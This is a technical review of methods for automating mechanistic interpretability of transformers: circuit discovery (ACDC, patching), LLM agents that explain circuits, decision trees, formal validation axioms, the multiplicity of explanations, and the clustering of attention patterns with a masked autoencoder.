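# Automating mechanistic interpretability with attention-pattern analysis and rule learning

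## How a transformer is taken apart, and which steps still need a person

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to recover a trained neural network's computation in a form people can read. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to reverse-engineering a compiled program into source code. A researcher has every number in the network, just as an engineer has every byte of the program, but neither has the names and comments explaining what each part is for.

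Mechanistic interpretability has two different aims. In circuit analysis, researchers look for the part of a network that produces one behaviour. A full interpretation is a readable program that matches the whole model, and researchers have mostly attempted this on very small networks. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) attempted a full interpretation of a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true (the 2-SAT problem). Each formula is a list of clauses such as "a is true OR b is false", and it can be true only if some choice of values satisfies every clause at once. Palumbo and colleagues read attention patterns in the transformer's first block and fitted decision trees to its second. Both techniques automate part of the analyst's work.

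### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. These scores are called logits. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is now a standard subject of interpretability research, splits the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" into fourteen tokens (thirteen words and the comma) and scores "Mary" above "John" as the next token. Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI).

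Each token starts out as a vector from a lookup table, and every layer of the model adds something to that vector. The running sum at a position is the residual stream. For position $i$ and layer $l$,

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l},$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $f$ that of its MLP. Because layers only ever add, a component in layer 5 can read what a component in layer 2 wrote, with no direct wire between them.

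Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. A head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query $q_i$ at the current position, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})},$$

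with $d_k$ the length of the query and key vectors. This function, the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights of each row add up to 1. The head then outputs the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, which a further matrix maps back into the residual stream. With invented numbers: if at the final "to" the scaled products with "Mary", the first "John" and "store" are 3, 1 and 0, and all the others are very low, the exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the weights come to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The output is then mostly whatever the head copies from "Mary".

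The attention pattern is the full table of weights $A$ for one head and one input. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so this one sentence yields 144 patterns of fourteen rows each. A pattern shows where a head draws from, but not what it copies, which depends on the values. Rai and colleagues describe how Wang and colleagues, in their 2022 study of IOI, investigated a head in layer 9 that attends strongly to "Mary". Its pattern suggested that it was a "name mover", a head that copies whichever name it attends to. To test this, Wang and colleagues computed what the head would write if it attended perfectly to a name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

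The MLP works on each position separately. Its hidden units are called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, adds a constant, applies a non-linear function, and writes a fixed vector, scaled by the result, into the stream. Many neurons respond to more than one feature, where a feature is a property of the input such as being written in French. For example, a single neuron may fire both for French and for text in Base64, an encoding of data as letters and digits. The usual explanation is that models store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

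Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo this. An SAE turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer vector $f(h) = g(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$ with few non-zero entries, and rebuilds the original as $\hat h = W_{dec}f(h) + b_{dec}$. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on activity, $\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(h)\|_1$, where a larger $\lambda$ forces fewer entries to be active. Each entry is a candidate feature. The loss has no term for whether a person can understand an entry, so a person or another language model still has to read the texts that activate it and name it.

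### Switching parts off

The steps so far involve only observation. To find out whether a component contributes to the answer, researchers intervene on it. Ablation switches a component off or holds it at a substitute value. Zero is the simplest substitute, but the component may never have been zero in training, so the unusual value itself may cause any damage. An average over many inputs is milder, but it can also be unrealistic. If a component's activations lie on a circle, for example, their mean is at the centre, where no real activation falls.

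Activation patching takes the substitute from another real input and uses three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence above and gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John". In the corrupt run, it processes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John", and the researcher saves all the activations. In the patch run, the model processes the first sentence again with one head's output replaced by the saved one. If the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" falls sharply, the model's answer depended on that head. The reverse patch, from the clean run into the corrupt one, tests whether the head's output is enough to restore the answer "Mary". The difference between the two logits is a better measure than either alone because it cancels the effect of components that raise every name's logit equally.

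A known problem with patching one component at a time is that other components can compensate. In GPT-2 small, removing a name mover head may change little because backup heads take over. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured an effect of only 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups. When they held downstream components at their original values to prevent this, the order reversed, with an effect of 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

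### The usual workflow

An analyst who wants to explain how GPT-2 small answers "Mary" goes through roughly these steps.

1. Choose a behaviour, a dataset that brings it out and a metric. For IOI that means many sentences of the same form with different names, corrupted partners for them, and the logit difference. *Done by a person.*
2. Choose the units of analysis: whole heads and MLPs, single neurons, SAE features, or a separate copy of each unit for every token position. *Done by a person.*
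3. Find the components and connections that matter. *Automated, once steps 1 and 2 are settled.*
4. Say what each one computes. *Partly automated.*
5. Test the claim. *Partly automated: software runs the interventions, while a person usually decides which ones would count against the claim.*

The first two choices limit every later step. Wang and colleagues took attention heads as their units and left the MLPs out of the analysis, so their 26-head circuit could not have included an MLP, even if MLPs contributed to the behaviour. The behaviour also has to be one the model performs reliably, or there may be no settled mechanism to find.

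*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) sets this practice down as a workflow and automates the search step. Its algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each component, it takes the incoming connections in turn, replaces the value each one carries with the value from a corrupted input, and measures how far the model's output probabilities move from the original ones (the KL divergence). If the replacement increases this divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. The connections that remain at the end form the circuit.

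ACDC's main demonstration used a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and they covered all five types of component in the hand-made circuit. ACDC was less reliable on other tasks. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it did badly with corrupted inputs and perfectly with zeros. On IOI, it tended to miss the heads that push against the right answer, because deleting them doesn't worsen the metric. The "true" circuits used to judge ACDC were also imperfect, since people had worked them out and often reported gaps in them. ACDC returned a graph without explaining what the connections were for, so a researcher still had to work that out.

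Later methods were mostly designed to run faster. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every component from two forward passes and one backward pass. Its estimates were nearly worthless for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where their correlation with real patching was 0.006, but *RelP* (2025) raised that correlation to 0.956. A common benchmark, *MIB* (2025), and the competition built on it supplied tasks and counterfactual prompts for models of up to 8 billion parameters. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues describe the competition in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). The strongest entries combined several methods' scores or dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples. *CircuitKIT* (2026) put thirteen discovery algorithms into one toolkit. By 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also had a method that learns which sets of heads to patch together, and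 they ran it on models as large as Llama-3.1-8B.

### Finding, describing and checking

An "automated" method can be one in which a computer finds the components, describes them, or checks the descriptions. Progress on these three tasks has been very uneven.

Finding a circuit is the most automated step, though the circuit a search returns may not be the only one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on a simple copying task in five models, changing only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. They obtained 75 circuits. The connections differed with token frequency, but the models seemed to use the same mechanism for rare and common tokens. Connections specific to one frequency band also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model a core shared across most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.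 The same procedure could detect separate mechanisms, since it told them apart in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. A mechanism inferred directly from a list of connections therefore partly reflects accidents of the search.

The recent approach to describing components is to let a language model do what a researcher does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HyVE, an agent that receives a known circuit, inspects attention patterns and activations, proposes a role for each component and writes code to test the proposal. On 163 components of small transformers with known programs inside, HyVE picked the right one of five role labels up to 79% of the time, compared with 44% for always giving the most common label. Its free-text descriptions, which are what an analyst would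 want, did less well, with a best score of 0.59 out of 1.

A formula can also assign the labels if they are coarse enough. *S^3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) searches for components and labels them in the same training run, classing each as either passing information along or transforming it. A component counts as transforming if it changes how similar the tokens' vectors are to one another. This removes the human judge, but the scheme labels name movers "transforming", although the evidence from IOI is that these heads copy names. Neither label would show that names are involved.

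Checking is the weakest of the three. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but then failed in planning or running the test. Only 52% of code executions ran without error when the agent used GPT-5.4, against 93% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Comparing an agent's answers with published human ones is not a safe substitute for testing them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in Pythia-160M that earlier work had labelled a "previous-token" head. On 150 ordinary text samples, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. They also found signs that their agent's language model had memorised at least one of the published circuits, so agreement with the literature may show only recall. To avoid relying on human labels, Palumbo and colleagues use four formal tests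 that count how often an interpretation and the network disagree.

### Decision trees and their scores

Decision trees are attractive here because a computer can score a fitted tree directly against the component it describes. A tree applies yes/no tests to the input, one after another, and ends in a prediction. As a made-up example, suppose a tree has been fitted to an MLP neuron's activations on one set of sentences. It first tests whether a name occurs twice and, if so, whether the verb is "gave". It predicts an activation of 3 if both are true and 0 otherwise. The neuron has the following activations at the last token of four other sentences, all beginning "When Mary and John went to the store".

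| Sentence continues | Name occurs twice? | Verb is "gave"? | Actual activation | Tree's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John gave a drink to | yes | yes | 3 | 3 |
| Mary gave a book to | yes | yes | 2 | 3 |
| John talked to | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| Susan gave a drink to | no | yes | 0 | 0 |

R-squared measures how well the tree predicts the size of the activation. It is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared distances from the average. The errors here are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so their squares add up to 2. The average activation is 1.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 5, so R-squared is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. R-squared is 1 for a perfect tree and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average.

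Often the tree only has to predict whether the neuron is active at all. Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real. The tree predicts two, both correct, so precision is 1. Recall is the share of real activations that the tree predicts, here two out of three, or 0.67. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.8. Accuracy would be a poor guide. If a neuron fires on 1% of tokens, a tree that always predicts "inactive" is 99% accurate but has a recall of zero.

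Precision and recall can also help show what is wrong with a description. Rai and colleagues describe a classifier that uses a few neurons to detect French text. High precision with low recall may mean that the neurons respond to something narrower, such as French nouns. In the table, the tree's rule, "a name occurs twice AND the verb is 'gave'", is too narrow because the neuron also fires a little for "talked".

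The fitting procedure determined the order of the questions and the predicted values, but a person chose the two columns the questions could use, which recorded repeated names and the verb. If the second column had held sentence length instead, the algorithm would have searched for a rule about length. A low score on new sentences would then have shown that something was missing, but not which column to add.

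## Testing whether an extracted explanation is right

A decision tree's F1 score covers only one neuron, so a tool that produces a program for a whole network needs a score for the whole program. To run unattended, the tool has to compute that score itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions on its explanations, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells out. An explanation has to concern the network itself rather than, for example, the method for sampling words from its output. It also has to refer to things that exist inside the network, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. These conditions don't provide a numerical score, unlike the four tests of Palumbo and colleagues, which they call axioms.

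### Two programs and the maps between them

Palumbo and colleagues treat the network as a program with steps $t_1, \dots, t_n$, which may be layers, blocks or parts of blocks. The interpretation is a second program with the same number of steps, $h_1, \dots, h_n$. The network's steps pass vectors of numbers to each other, while the interpretation's steps pass symbols such as "true" or "the third clause", so comparing them requires translating in both directions. The abstraction function $\alpha_i$ turns the network's activations after step $i$ into symbols, and the concretization function $\gamma_i$ turns symbols back into activations. Both functions come from abstract interpretation, a method for checking software by running a simplified version of it.

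In an invented example, a tiny network receives two digits and should answer "yes" if they add up to 10 or more. Its first step writes roughly a tenth of the sum into one hidden unit, and its second step answers "yes" if that unit is above 0.95. The proposed interpretation first adds the digits, then checks whether the sum is at least 10. Here $\alpha_1$ multiplies the hidden unit's activation by 10 and rounds it to a whole number, and $\gamma_1$ divides a sum by 10. The digits and the answer are already symbols, so the input and output maps leave them unchanged.

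| Digits | Network's activation | Activation after $\alpha_1$ | Program's sum | Network's answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 5 | 1.23 | 12 | 12 | yes | yes |
| 2, 3 | 0.56 | 6 | 5 | no | no |
| 4, 5 | 0.97 | 10 | 9 | yes | no |

### The four axioms

Let $T_i$ be the network's first $i$ steps, $H_i$ the program's first $i$ steps, and $T_{>i}$ the rest of the network. Each axiom must hold at every step $i$ with error rate at most $\epsilon$ over inputs $x$ drawn from a fixed distribution.

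**Prefix equivalence** compares the two programs when both have run from the start:

$$\Pr[\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(\alpha_0(x))] \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

The network's activations after step $i$, translated into symbols, should match the program's symbols after the same step. The program fails this test on the digits 2 and 3 because after the first step the network has 6 and the program has 5, even though the network and the program both finally answer "no".

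**Component equivalence** checks one step at a time:

$$\Pr[\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))] \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

Each step of the program starts from the network's previous state, so mistakes in earlier steps don't affect the comparison. For the digits 4 and 5, the program's second step receives 10, outputs "yes" and matches the network. Prefix equivalence fails at the same step, because the program starting from the digits gets 9 and outputs "no".

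**Prefix replaceability** looks at the network's final answer:

$$\Pr[t(x) = T_{>i}(\gamma_i(H_i(\alpha_0(x))))] \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

The program runs for $i$ steps, $\gamma_i$ translates its symbols into activations, and the network computes the rest from those activations. The final answer should match the one the network gives when it runs alone. For the inputs 2 and 3, the program's 5 becomes 0.50 and the network still answers "no". For 4 and 5, the program's 9 becomes 0.90 and the network answers "no", although it answers "yes" when it runs alone.

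**Component replaceability** swaps out a single step and leaves the network running before and after it:

$$\Pr[t(x) = T_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))))] \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

Replacing only the second step for 4 and 5 leaves the answer at "yes".

The equivalence axioms can catch a mistake that never reaches the output, like the wrong sum for 2 and 3. The replaceability axioms can catch an interpretation whose symbols match but leave out information in the activations that later steps use. The two kinds of test can rank interpretations differently. Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules for the neurons in the 2-SAT model's second block. The simpler set predicted the neurons less well but changed the final answer less often.

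### Why checking each step is not enough

A program can be unreliable even if each of its steps is nearly always right. Suppose a program has 12 steps and each disagrees with the network on 5% of inputs. If the errors are independent, all 12 steps are right on $0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$ of inputs, so at least one step is wrong on about 46% of inputs. In the worst case, no two errors fall on the same input, and this rises to 12 × 5% = 60%.

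Palumbo and colleagues prove this worst case in general. The program is right after step $i+1$ whenever it was right after step $i$ and step $i+1$ handles that input correctly. Each step can therefore add at most $\epsilon$ to the prefix error, which is at most $i\epsilon$ after $i$ steps. With 5% error per step, the bound reaches 100% at step 20 and no longer rules anything out. They could derive a similar bound for replaceability only by assuming that every network step is invertible and that $\gamma_i$ exactly undoes $\alpha_i$. ReLU, a common activation function, breaks the first assumption because it turns every negative number into zero.

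The real error can be much smaller than the bound because an earlier mistake may not affect a later step. The first step of Palumbo and colleagues' 2-SAT program lists the clauses in the formula. In one test, they deliberately damaged this step by replacing each clause with a random one 1% of the time. Each formula has ten clauses, so the first step was wrong on almost 10% of formulas. The component error rates of the later steps did not change, so an analyst checking only those steps would have missed the damage. The prefix-equivalence error rate at the final output, which can only be measured by running the whole chain, rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. The increase was much smaller than 10 points because the last step combines many yes/no results, and one wrong result often leaves the answer unchanged.

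### How certain an error rate is

The error rate for each axiom is the share of test inputs on which the two sides of the equation differ. The inputs don't need correct answers attached, because the reference is the network's own behaviour. A finite test can miss rare disagreements, so Palumbo and colleagues report an upper limit, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound. If the true error rate were equal to this bound, a test of the same size would find as few disagreements as they observed, or fewer, 5% of the time.

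The calculation is short when the test finds no disagreement. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ agreements in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n$ = 80,000, the bound is about 0.000037, the figure for the first step of the 2-SAT program. With 100 inputs and no disagreement, it would be about 0.03. Eight disagreements in 80,000 inputs give an observed rate of 0.0001 and a bound of about 0.00018.

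The bound only covers inputs drawn in the same way as the test set. For the 2-SAT model, these are random formulas with ten clauses and at most five variables, and a computer can generate as many as needed. Ordinary text has no equally obvious distribution, so whoever chooses the test sentences for a language model also determines what kind of text the error rate applies to.

### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

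Two older frameworks also test an interpretation by intervening on the network. In causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues have developed since 2021, a researcher matches each variable of a proposed algorithm to some part of the network, changes both in the corresponding way, and checks whether the outputs still agree. The change is usually an interchange, which replaces a value computed on a base input with the corresponding value from a source input. In the toy network, suppose the base input is 2 and 3 and the source input is 7 and 5. Setting the algorithm's sum to 12, its value for the source, makes the algorithm output "yes". Inserting the source's activation of 1.23 while the network processes 2 and 3 makes the network output "yes" too. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such trials on which the outputs agree.

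Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, intervenes only on the network. The researcher replaces an activation with one from another input that is equivalent under the interpretation. For example, if the interpretation is that only the sum of two numbers matters, replacing the activation for 7 and 5 with the one for 4 and 8 should not change the answer.

Palumbo and colleagues object that causal abstraction and causal scrubbing test an interpretation mainly by its outputs. By their account, causal abstraction maps activations to symbols but not back, while causal scrubbing has a form of the map back but no map to symbols. Neither method directly checks that the program's intermediate values match the network's. They illustrate this with an example from Scheurer and colleagues (2023). Suppose the network stores $1/x$ at some point. One interpretation correctly has $1/x$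 there, and another has $x$ but computes the same final result. Two inputs with the same $x$ also have the same $1/x$, so exchanging their activations has no effect. Both interpretations get a perfect score from causal scrubbing, and IIA cannot distinguish them either.

The axioms separate the right interpretation from the wrong one only if the analyst restricts the two maps, for example to linear functions. Otherwise $\alpha$ can compute the reciprocal, and the wrong interpretation passes. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this and expect an analyst to prefer the interpretation that leaves less of the computation to the maps.

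The frameworks also differ less in theory than in practice. Geiger and colleagues noted in 2025 that the abstraction map can be run backwards to serve as a concretization. Palumbo and colleagues answer that many activations may correspond to one symbol, in which case the network would have to process a whole set of activations at once. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) add that IIA is weaker than full causal abstraction, which requires the algorithm to account for every state of the network.

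Later work on causal abstraction showed that a flexible enough map can make a wrong explanation look right. Geiger and colleagues had introduced distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find where a network stores a variable that is spread over many neurons. Researchers normally restrict this search to linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) removed the restriction and proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some map aligns any network with any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also trained non-linear maps on language models with random weights, which cannot do the IOI task, and reached 100% IIA on it. Because these models had learned no mechanism, the success must have come from the map. As the language models were trained, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. This suggests that researchers should report a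 map's complexity alongside its accuracy, though Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade one against the other.

An automated tool that adjusts $\alpha$ to lower its own error rate can easily end up with a map that solves the task by itself, a problem that a person building $\alpha$ by hand would probably notice. Someone therefore has to limit which maps the tool can use before the search begins.

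### What the axioms leave to a person

Someone also has to build the maps from scratch for each interpretation. For the first step of the 2-SAT model, Palumbo and colleagues worked out a typical activation vector for every possible clause. Their $\alpha$ looks up the most similar vector, and their $\gamma$ inserts it. A different interpretation of the same network could need different maps.

The axioms also require exact equality, so the program's intermediate values and the network's output must be discrete. How they are made discrete can decide the result. Palumbo and colleagues tested a published explanation of a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, in which the intermediate values are sines and cosines. They first counted two intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream, and the explanation matched the network on every test input. When they rounded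 the same values to one decimal place, the error rate for the middle step was 100%, so the explanation predicted the network's output without reproducing its intermediate values to that precision.

None of the four axioms measures how readable an explanation is. A line-by-line copy of the network's arithmetic would agree with the network perfectly but explain nothing. Palumbo and colleagues leave the analyst to judge readability, and they describe the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. They also sketch two stricter conditions, which require that software compile the readable program back into a network with the same architecture, or even the same weights. Neither condition is easy to establish, and they did not apply them to their own examples.

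Redundant heads can hide a wrong description, just as they can hide the effect of patching. Palumbo and colleagues propose replacing several parts at once, but they have no efficient way to test all the combinations. They also did not score the IOI circuit. Its published description does not specify how the model combines heads with the same role, or what information one group of heads passes to the name movers. A tool would have to fill in these details before it could run the test.

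### When several explanations pass

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to test every circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, requiring every gate to follow from the gates before it, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit. They also tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

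Their condition on the gates is close to component equivalence with no errors allowed, applied to a circuit instead of the full network. Since there are no errors to compound, adding a prefix test would not have removed the rival explanations. The task made rival explanations likely because XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise added in training. But the median number of circuit-based explanations also rose with network size, from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, but never eliminated the rival explanations.

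In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first result. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of their combined total. Each predicted the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. Removing either circuit and running the rest of the model, a standard check for completeness, gave about 46% accuracy, slightly below chance. An analyst who had found only one of these circuits would have had good reason to think it was the mechanism.

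Small groups of neurons can also be interchangeable. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three language models two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from a question about the first step often made a model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened mostly when the model was unsure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the results.

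Another experiment by Yavuz shows how a weak control can make a bad explanation look right. Setting 12 neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the same 12 activations with their values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that this signal depended on the particular city.

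### One mechanism or many?

The token-frequency experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues suggested that different circuits need not mean different mechanisms. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis instead of the input data and got a less reassuring result. The study analysed IOI in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of published settings for seven choices, including the metric and the ablation method. A fixed rule turned each of the 7,561 usable results into a short statement about where the behaviour is located and how many components it involves. Two results chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers.

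Some of that disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. About a third had only ten connections. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the disagreement fell to 27%, below the 38% for random circuits but still substantial. The circuits' behaviour also agreed hardly more than chance, so they were not just interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed, and circuits may be equivalent under one method but not across methods. Mahale's evidence covers one model and one task.

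Some multiplicity is inherent in explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an interpretation is always relative to a level of detail. The toy network's two descriptions, "adds two digits" and "checks for a carry", are therefore compatible. The paper also concludes that comparing interpretations usefully requires limits on the permitted maps, consistent with Sutter and colleagues' findings. Rival algorithms at the same level of detail, which Méloux and colleagues deliberately looked for, are the harder case.

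Retraining a model can also change which explanation is correct. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks with perfect accuracy and defines circuit size as the smallest number of components that carry a given variable. Ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a size of three, and one had a size of four. A tool's explanation of one trained network therefore needs testing again on the next, even if the two networks give identical answers.

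Whether a single explanation is enough depends on its use. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for predicting or controlling a model without being the only one possible. Choosing the smallest circuit is convenient, but they see little reason to reject another because it has one more node. A single explanation is not enough for an auditor who wants to know how a model reaches its decisions, because another auditor using the same tool with different settings might report an incompatible one. A tool can look for alternative explanations by repeating its search with Chen and colleagues' overlap penalty, then report which parts recur. As Chen and colleagues collected 20 good circuits for IOI in GPT-2, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking.

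## Sorting attention patterns automatically

Researchers need an explanation of an attention head before they can test it. They usually get one by drawing the head's attention pattern as a heat map, with a row for each attending position, a column for each position it can attend to, and darker cells for larger weights. The upper right half is empty because no position attends to a later one. One person can look through the 144 maps that GPT-2 small produces for a sentence. StarCoder2-15B, an open model for writing code, has 1,920 heads, so 10,000 inputs produce more than 19 million maps.

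### Patterns with names

Some patterns turn up in so many models that researchers have named them. Four of the best known each have a simple score, the average attention weight a head gives to one kind of position.

| Pattern | On the heat map | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | A diagonal line just below the main diagonal | Average of $A_{i,i-1}$ |
| First-token | A vertical line at the left edge | Average of $A_{i,1}$ |
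| Duplicate-token | Dark cells where the row and the column have the same token | Average weight on earlier copies of the current token |
| Induction | Dark cells one column to the right of those | Average weight on the tokens that came after earlier copies |

A strong first-token pattern rarely means that the first token matters. The weights in each row must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to copy still has to put its weight somewhere, often on the first token. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* lists sink heads, retrieval heads (which fetch a detail from far back in a long text) and diagonal traces as patterns that earlier work had identified without a common explanation.

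Induction heads continue a repetition. If "cup" came after "red" earlier in the text, an induction head at the next "red" attends to "cup", and copying "cup" gives the model a good guess at the next token. To measure this, researchers give the model a block of $L$ random tokens twice. Only the repetition helps to predict a random token, and the target for position $i$ in the second copy is always position $i-L+1$. The induction score is

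$$S_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} A_{i,\,i-L+1}.$$

For example, take the block "red cup sky" shown twice, so that $L$ = 3. An invented head has these weights in the last three rows of its pattern:

| Attending position | red (1) | cup (2) | sky (3) | red (4) | cup (5) | sky (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red (4) | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
| cup (5) | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.10 | 0.05 | |
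| sky (6) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The induction targets are in bold. Their weights add up to 2.10, so the score is 2.10/3 = 0.70. The duplicate-token score for the same rows is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.07. A head that spread its weight evenly would have an induction score of (1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6)/3 = 0.21, which is high only because the sequence is short. With a block of 50 tokens, this score falls to about 0.014, so a high score is much less likely to be an accident.

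Software can compute these scores for every head in a model, but a person has to think of the pattern first and choose the cutoff. The results also depend on the choice of text, as Haklay and colleagues found with the mislabelled "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M.

### Sorting by eye

The alternative to defining attention patterns in advance is to look at the heads first and name the patterns that appear. Davis and Sukthankar did this in *Decoding Chess Mastery* for all 144 heads of a chess model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small. They averaged each head's pattern over the first 20 tokens of 1,000 games and named the shapes they saw. The model reads each move as two tokens, one for the square the piece leaves and one for the square it reaches. "Columns" heads attend only to earlier starting squares or only to earlier destinations. "Big Checkers" heads attend to the past moves of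 one of the two players.

The four most frequent patterns accounted for 37 of the 144 heads, and 20 of those were Big Checkers. Some heads combined several patterns, and three in the last layer had no clear pattern. Davis and Sukthankar think those three probably depend on the state of the game, which averaging hides. Averaging works for the other heads because chess notation is so regular. The seventh token, for example, is a starting square in every game. In ordinary text or code, the seventh token could be anything, so averaging over many inputs would blur most patterns. A sorting method for text or code therefore has to handle each input separately.

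### Treating patterns as images

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) treats each attention pattern as a greyscale image and sorts the images using a vision model called AP-MAE. The model is a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in the hidden parts of an image.

The patterns came from three StarCoder2 models, with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. The models' training data is public, so Katzy and colleagues could pick Java files that the models had not seen. In each file they hid a random stretch of 3 to 10 tokens for the model to restore, and they cut the input to 256 tokens so that all patterns had the same size. They kept only patterns from correct completions, because wrong completions might come with unusual patterns that could disrupt training. They used only a quarter of the heads in each layer for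 each input, which let them include more inputs.

Each pattern is a 256 × 256 image, which AP-MAE divides into 64 square patches. It drops the 28 patches that lie entirely above the diagonal, which are always empty, and hides half of the rest. An encoder turns the visible patches into vectors, and a decoder reconstructs the hidden patches from these vectors. The network can do this well only if it learns regularities, such as a diagonal line continuing from one patch into the next.

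Before training, Katzy and colleagues take the natural logarithm of every attention weight, which preserves the order of the weights. Without this step, the few tokens that receive most of the attention would dominate the reconstruction loss. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another 0.01, and the decoder guesses 0.7 and 0.001. The squared errors are 0.01 and about 0.00008, so training would focus almost entirely on the large weight, even though the guess for the small one is wrong by a factor of ten. After taking logarithms, the squared errors are about 0.02 and 5.3, so small weights also influence training.

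To check that taking logarithms was necessary, Katzy and colleagues trained an identical model on the raw weights. In the example they show, this model produced corrupted patches, while the model trained on logarithms restored the main lines. The evidence for log scaling is how the reconstructions look, because the losses on these examples (0.0005 for raw weights and 0.0033 for logarithms) are on different scales and can't be compared directly.

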